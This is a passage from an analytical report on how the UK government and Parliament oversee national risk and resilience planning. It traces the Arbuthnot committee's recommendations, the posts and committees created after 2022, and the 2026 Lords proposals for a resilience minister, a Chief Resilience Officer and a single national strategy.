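Letwin's argument does not rule out a useful role for a minister. Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, supported an outside body, but said that within government, in a crisis, he most wanted to know who was in charge. An auditor cannot settle that, but a minister could decide which department should protect the timing systems, and an auditor could report a year later on whether it had. The Arbuthnot committee treated the two as alternatives, but the country could sensibly have both.

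### The ministerial committee

The Arbuthnot committee wanted ministers to take more part in risk planning. The National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies had co-ordinated the work across departments and signed off the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment, but the government suspended the subcommittee in July 2019. Hargreaves said that the committees dealing with Brexit and Covid-19 then handled many of its questions. In paragraph 70 of its House of Lords report, the Arbuthnot committee asked the government to restore the subcommittee, or create an equivalent, before the next assessment, and the government accepted the recommendation.

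Dame Margaret Beckett, who chaired Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy, had given a reason not to expect too much from this. Under the government's 2018 biosecurity strategy, a subcommittee of the Council was supposed to supervise progress, but as far as she could see, it had never met.

By July 2026 the government had a subcommittee called National Security Council (Resilience). Dame Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that it could gather the right people in a room "to deal with whatever the crisis is", whereas paragraph 70 had been about what ministers do before a crisis. A week earlier, McGuinness had warned that further committees attached to the Council become redundant, because they look fantastic on a chart but nobody does business through them.

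### The posts created after 2022

In August 2022 the government split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in two. According to the Emergency Planning College, which trains people for the Cabinet Office, a COBR Unit, named after the government's crisis meetings, would lead the response to acute emergencies. A National Resilience Framework Team would work on long-term preparation in a different secretariat. The division was sensible because staff who handle both are liable to drop preparation whenever an emergency begins. Kit Malthouse announced the split as Minister for Resilience and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office post, and moved to the Department for Education three weeks later.

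The government also planned a Head of Resilience to oversee departments' emergency planning and improve co-operation between them (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). In January 2023 a peer asked about progress in creating the role, and later in the debate Baroness Chapman of Darlington had to check whether the minister had said that the government had appointed someone (Parallel Parliament). The role was closer to what the Arbuthnot committee wanted than the Treasury's Head of the Risk Profession, because it covered departments' plans for emergencies. But its holder would work for the government whose preparations needed checking, and evidently did not yet have the public profile that Sir David Spiegelhalter had recommended.

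The 2022 split was still in place in February 2024, when the witnesses listed in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government resilience* (2024) included Matthew Clarke as Resilience Director and Hargreaves as director of COBR. Directors are two grades below permanent secretaries, so neither man could challenge an accounting officer as an equal. In July 2026 Hargreaves gave evidence once more as Director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which suggests the government had at least partly reversed the split.

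Some places have had their own Chief Resilience Officers. Kathy Oldham was Greater Manchester's when she gave evidence to a Lords committee (UK Parliament), and the government reported on such local officers in July 2026. These officers can bring together a region's emergency services, councils and hospitals, but they have no authority over a Whitehall department with poor plans.

### The leadership proposals of 2026

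In 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee proposed two much more senior posts, a Cabinet minister for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of permanent secretary. Its main reason, according to *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), was that fragmented leadership kept national plans from being turned into consistent action. In *Are we ready?* the committee counted dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to one another.

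The committee's witnesses had disagreed about ministerial responsibility for resilience. De Minckwitz wanted a named minister with enough time for the job, who would meet resilience ministers from every department twice a year with the Treasury present. McGuinness answered that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster already had the role, and that junior ministers cannot get government to act without senior backing. The committee tried to satisfy both by proposing a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. But Cabinet ministers usually get their influence from a large budget or closeness to the Prime Minister, and a minister for resilience alone might have neither. The annual statement the committee wanted from the Prime Minister could help by giving the Prime Minister a reason to back the minister.

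As a permanent secretary, the Chief Resilience Officer could challenge other permanent secretaries as an equal, which would correct a weakness of the posts created since 2022. The officer would also probably stay longer than a minister such as Malthouse. But unlike the Government Chief Risk Officer, the Chief Resilience Officer would help a minister run the system and could not judge it independently. Chisholm's objection therefore has more force against this post. The government could largely answer it by putting the officer in charge of problems that fall between departments and leaving accounting officers responsible for their own plans.

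Eagle had rejected a minister solely for resilience four months before the committee reported. She told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that it helps to have a minister whose brief also covers terrorism and organised crime, because risks are increasingly interconnected. Hargreaves added that a wholly distinct model would lead people to treat resilience as separate from the rest of their work. Chisholm had made a similar point about a chief risk officer in 2022.

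Eagle's argument supports a minister with authority across many departments, but it does not show that the minister should also have other jobs. Her brief combined resilience with security work, which has little to do with floods or disease. Westminster Brief's *National resilience* reports that an MP had complained in a Commons debate in June 2026 that the Security Minister's portfolio did not come close to covering the full range of threats. Eagle also said that the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister convened the resilience meetings, so responsibility was divided and O'Donnell's question about who was in charge would not have had a simple answer.

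Governments normally reply to Lords committees within two months, so a formal response to the report of 16 November was not due until January 2027. On 26 November the Cabinet Office updated *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), its list of the departments that lead on each kind of emergency. For the time being, this kept the arrangement that Eagle had defended.

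## Parliamentary scrutiny and the national resilience strategy

In paragraph 267 of its House of Lords report, the Arbuthnot committee asked both Houses to debate the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) every year. It also proposed a Joint Resilience and Contingencies Select Committee of MPs and peers, which would examine the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's work and see all the relevant papers, including the NSRA. The Office for Preparedness and Resilience would audit departments, and Parliament would debate its annual reports once ministers had signed them off. The National Audit Office would continue to examine risk management through its work on public spending.

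### Why Parliament had missed the problem

The committee based its finding that Parliament had been "too passive" about risk plans largely on evidence from Charlotte Pickles. She said that Parliament had played "no role whatever" in checking whether the country was ready for many of the risks. She added that the last parliamentary report on pandemic risk was more than a decade old and came from a Lords committee. Throughout that decade, the government had ranked a pandemic among the gravest threats to national security.

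Pickles also doubted that the Commons select committees would break down the barriers between departments, because each committee generally follows one department. The Education Committee covers schools and universities, and the Health Committee asks the health department about pandemics. Neither had an obvious reason to ask whether the Department for Education had a pandemic policy, whereas a committee on resilience would have had one.

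A yearly debate would not provide enough scrutiny on its own, since six hours spent on the NSRA's 130 or so risks would leave less than three minutes for each. But a fixed date would give ministers a reason to have answers ready, and the audits would give members facts to use. The joint committee was probably the most valuable parliamentary proposal, because its members could build up knowledge and call a minister back a year later to ask whether a missing plan now existed.

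### Publishing the NSRA

The Arbuthnot committee could have proposed showing the NSRA only to the new joint committee, but other members of Parliament would then have been unable to debate it usefully and would have had to take the joint committee's conclusions on trust. Secrecy would also have weakened the audits, because a finding that a department falls short of a benchmark means little to someone who cannot see the benchmark.

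Publishing most of the Official-Sensitive text would have avoided both problems. The committee proposed this in paragraph 225 under a "presumption of publication", which would have required officials to justify keeping a passage secret. In its March 2022 reply, the UK Government agreed to share as much as possible, but proposed instead that information should reach everyone who needs it "for awareness or action". Officials would then have to decide that somebody needed a passage before sharing it, and a scientist who only wanted to check an assumption about flooding might not qualify.

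In the same reply, ministers warned that publishing sensitive continuity plans for power stations and other critical infrastructure might help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold some entries on sabotage and cyberattack, but not the assumptions about heatwaves. The committee's exception for national security would have covered those sabotage and cyberattack entries.

The government has since published more in the National Risk Register but has kept the NSRA classified. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July, describes a new edition of the Register with more information on the common consequences of emergencies and the country's ability to respond. Expert panels with independent chairs now review the risks in the NSRA. They provide much of the outside challenge that the committee found missing in 2021, but they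 do not help MPs question ministers about the results.

### Who should present the audits

The awkward requirement for ministers to sign off the Office's annual reports was avoidable. The head of the National Audit Office, who is an officer of the House of Commons, can publish a critical report without a minister's approval. Departments can dispute the facts before publication and reply afterwards, but they cannot veto the findings.

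The Office could have worked in the same way, with the auditor sending its report straight to Parliament and the minister signing a separate reply. Parliament would then have had the criticism and a minister to answer for it. Under the committee's wording, a minister who disliked a finding might have delayed the report or asked for gentler language.

The government had deferred a decision on the Office, so there were no audit reports to put before Parliament. By 2026 it had set up some of the audit process inside the Cabinet Office. Officials now assess 23 national response capabilities, and for the 2026 assessment they set up a dedicated team to challenge the results. The Cabinet Office calls this an internal assessment and reported that it was acting on "systemic findings", but its account of the exercise does not say what they were. It also piloted an independent review of preparedness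 in December 2025 and promised a series of outside panels on the most serious risks. If the panels publish their conclusions, Parliament will have something close to the audits that the Arbuthnot committee wanted.

### From a yearly debate to a yearly statement

In March 2022 the government accepted the yearly debate without qualification. It also welcomed scrutiny by "any new Joint Select Committee", but this did not commit ministers to anything because the two Houses would have to create the committee.

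In January 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, told peers that the government would make an annual statement to Parliament on civil contingencies risk and its own performance (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Lord Browne, a member of the Arbuthnot committee, argued that outside experts would help members scrutinise the statement, and suggested that a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee report to Parliament. Neville-Rolfe rejected the suggestion. She thought the existing committee system, which Pickles had criticised, was the most effective way to hold departments to account.

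A statement is a weaker form of scrutiny than the debate the government had accepted, because the minister chooses what to talk about and members respond mainly with short questions. A debate on the NSRA would have started from the government's own list of risks, including those it had done little about. Lord Harris of Haringey saw this problem. When Neville-Rolfe said in September 2023 that the government intended to make its first statement that year, Harris asked whether it would set out the mitigation in place for each risk in the Register (Hansard, 2023).

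Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, made the first annual statement in December 2023. In July 2025, under a new government, ministers made a statement on their Resilience Action Plan, describing resilience as both "deep strength" and a form of insurance (the Lords version is in Hansard (2025)). According to Hansard, they told the Commons about support for local resilience forums, the promotion of a website on preparing for emergencies, and £15 million to help fill gaps in biological security. MPs learned from this what the government was doing, but not whether any particular department was ready.

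The yearly debate on the NSRA does not appear to have become a regular event. Parliament has debated resilience, but largely because individual members asked for time. In June 2026 one MP secured a Commons debate on subjects including how to fund national resilience (Hansard). On 2 June, 28 speakers took part in a discussion in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Hansard, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026). Members are evidently interested, but they lack a regular slot and an agreed set of facts to debate.

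Parliament has not set up the joint committee either. In the July 2026 speech republished by Westminster Brief, a peer was still asking both Houses to create committees to scrutinise preparedness. The 2026 committee on national resilience had twelve members, all peers.

### The joint committee that already existed

Parliament already had a Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, drawn from both Houses and able to look across departments. In its report on biosecurity, the committee found "a striking absence of strategic leadership", and in October 2022 it told the Prime Minister to "get a much better grip" on protecting critical infrastructure. At an evidence session on resilience in March 2023, its witnesses included Harris and a risk specialist from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank (*UK Resilience*, 2023).

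This record weakens the case for a second joint committee. But the existing one also has to cover subjects such as defence and hostile states, and it can easily neglect a risk that is causing no immediate trouble until something goes wrong. Its biosecurity report came after Covid-19 had arrived. If Pickles was right about the previous decade, the committee had published nothing on pandemics while there was still time to prepare for Covid-19.

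Parliament could get most of the benefit of a new committee by requiring the existing one to examine the NSRA every year, with full access to the text and enough staff to follow up. A separate committee would have more time for resilience, but it would compete for members and might duplicate the existing committee's work. The Arbuthnot committee did not explain why it preferred a new body, even though it had heard from Dame Margaret Beckett, who chaired the existing committee.

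The National Audit Office has continued to bring resilience to MPs' attention. The Public Accounts Committee, which relies on its work, held a hearing on government resilience in February 2024. The request concerning the Audit Office was the easiest in paragraph 267 to meet, because the Arbuthnot committee had asked only for existing work to continue.

### A strategy promised before the report

The government promised a national resilience strategy in March 2021, in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and issued a call for evidence that July. The Arbuthnot committee, which reported in December, welcomed the plan, especially the promise to involve the whole of society. But it warned in paragraph 54 that the work should not stop if the UK achieved its stated ambition of becoming "the most resilient nation". Some risks grow more severe every year, so a country that does not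 keep improving its resilience becomes less safe.

The committee's most specific requests for the strategy, in paragraph 107 of the House of Lords report, were about international cooperation. The committee wanted the government to say how it would work in international forums, which agreements it wanted and what long-term funding it would provide. It also wanted the government to help set up global disease surveillance and arrangements for sharing data about new infections. It asked for the Research Councils, which fund British science, to pay more attention to the international side of risks.

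The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland supports this emphasis. Concern about volcanic ash led to the closure of 300 airports in 12 European countries, which affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 National Risk Register had mentioned volcanoes. Sir John Beddington, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, recalled that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland".

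Witnesses were less enthusiastic about new international bodies. Lord Ricketts wanted existing networks to work better. Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute said that Britain had become less active in them because of staff turnover and reduced resources. On this evidence, the request for long-term funding mattered more than the one for new agreements.

The UK Government accepted paragraph 107 in full. It left many harder questions to the coming strategy, including how to pay for resilience, who should be accountable for it and how to inform the public. Much of what ministers had agreed only "in principle" therefore depended on that strategy.

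### The 2022 Resilience Framework

The national resilience strategy appeared in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. The change of name confused people who had followed the subject closely. In the Lords debate in January 2023, Browne called the Framework a first step and looked forward to a strategy in "early 2023". Neville-Rolfe explained at the end of the debate that "national resilience strategy" had been the Framework's working title.

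The government organised the Framework around a shared understanding of risk, prevention where possible and a whole-of-society effort, all close to the Arbuthnot committee's own themes. Ministers also promised a UK Resilience Academy and a process for inviting industry and academics to challenge future versions of the NSRA. Arbuthnot called the Framework "a good start".

He was disappointed that it was "shy" about independent challenge. He also found "something ominous" in the promise that the Treasury would continue to ensure value for money, because the committee wanted the Treasury to change its approach (Hansard). Neville-Rolfe confirmed that departments would remain responsible for investing against their own risks. She would not commit to a register of critical infrastructure but agreed to keep the idea under review.

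The Framework also left the international questions unresolved. Browne urged ministers to consider the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's request that Britain press for a multinational resilience forum. Disease was a partial exception, because the government was already supporting a World Health Organization network for tracking pathogens, and it published a new Biological Security Strategy in 2023.

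### The 2025 Action Plan and its first year

The government elected in 2024 issued its own Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. The plan aims to assess continuously how resilient the country is, help the whole of society prepare and strengthen the public sector's arrangements. The government also published a Chronic Risks Analysis alongside it, covering medium- and long-term threats. This met much of the Arbuthnot committee's request for a longer view of slow-building dangers, for which it had suggested 15-year assessments. The NSRA now looks two to five years ahead.

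The July 2026 progress report lists some substantial achievements. The government had held Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic exercise, and used the first findings in a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy. The Cabinet Office had trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023. It had also trained ministers from several departments, as the Arbuthnot committee had specifically wanted. A public campaign on household preparedness was due later in the year. The committee had asked for a brochure every two years, modelled on Sweden's *If Crisis or War Comes*, but a campaign lasting several years could serve the same purpose.

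Other work had moved slowly. The committee had asked for several scenarios for any risk that could unfold in different ways, instead of a single reasonable worst case. The government agreed in March 2022 to include them where they would be useful. In July 2026 it was still reviewing how to consider multiple scenarios, and expected to start applying the lessons in 2027. It also announced that the UK Resilience Forum would hold its "inaugural meeting" that autumn, although it had set up a forum of the same name in 2021.

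Progress reports need an outside reader because they can make planned work look finished. In the foreword, the Security Minister lists "publishing a Transport Resilience Strategy" among the decisive actions the government has taken. A few pages later, the same strategy is listed among the things the government will do in 2026. Publication may have been close, but a member of Parliament who read only the foreword would have thought the strategy was already published.

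### The 2026 committee's call for a single strategy

By the summer of 2026 the government had published or promised separate plans for pandemics, energy, transport, cyber security and critical minerals, in addition to the Action Plan. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee responded in November by calling for one national strategy with clear responsibilities, common standards and measurable objectives. National, regional and local plans would have to work together, and the government would test them regularly. The committee wanted the strategy within six months, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026).

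Its main reason, set out in *Are we ready?*, was that existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time. A real crisis may combine several, or spread from one system to another. In 2023, Arbuthnot had given the example of an electricity grid failure that stops water pumps and cuts power to mobile phone masts. Separate plans for energy, water and communications might each look sound while assuming that the other two services still work.

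The committee also wanted a clear description of what preparedness should look like at every level, from national government to individual households. Without one, local officials cannot easily tell whether a plan is good enough or whether someone else is already doing the same work.

The delay risks officials spending another six months writing. A strategy in May 2027 would be the third overarching plan in less than five years, after the Framework and the Action Plan. The request for measurable objectives is the best reason to accept the delay. The government has set such objectives in its critical minerals strategy, which aims to meet 10 per cent of demand from domestic production and 20 per cent from recycling, and to take no more than 60 per cent of any mineral from one country. By contrast, much of the Action Plan's progress report lists meetings, guidance and pilots. MPs can check whether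 these happened, but cannot easily tell how much safer they made people.

The 2026 committee also wanted the Prime Minister to make the annual resilience statement, as part of its effort to move responsibility for resilience higher in government. A Security Minister can explain what the Cabinet Office has done, but has little power over a health or transport secretary who has neglected a plan. The Prime Minister can answer for all departments, and they would have good reason to fix obvious weaknesses before the statement. It would still be the government's own account of its performance, though MPs could compare it with the NATO results the committee wanted published.
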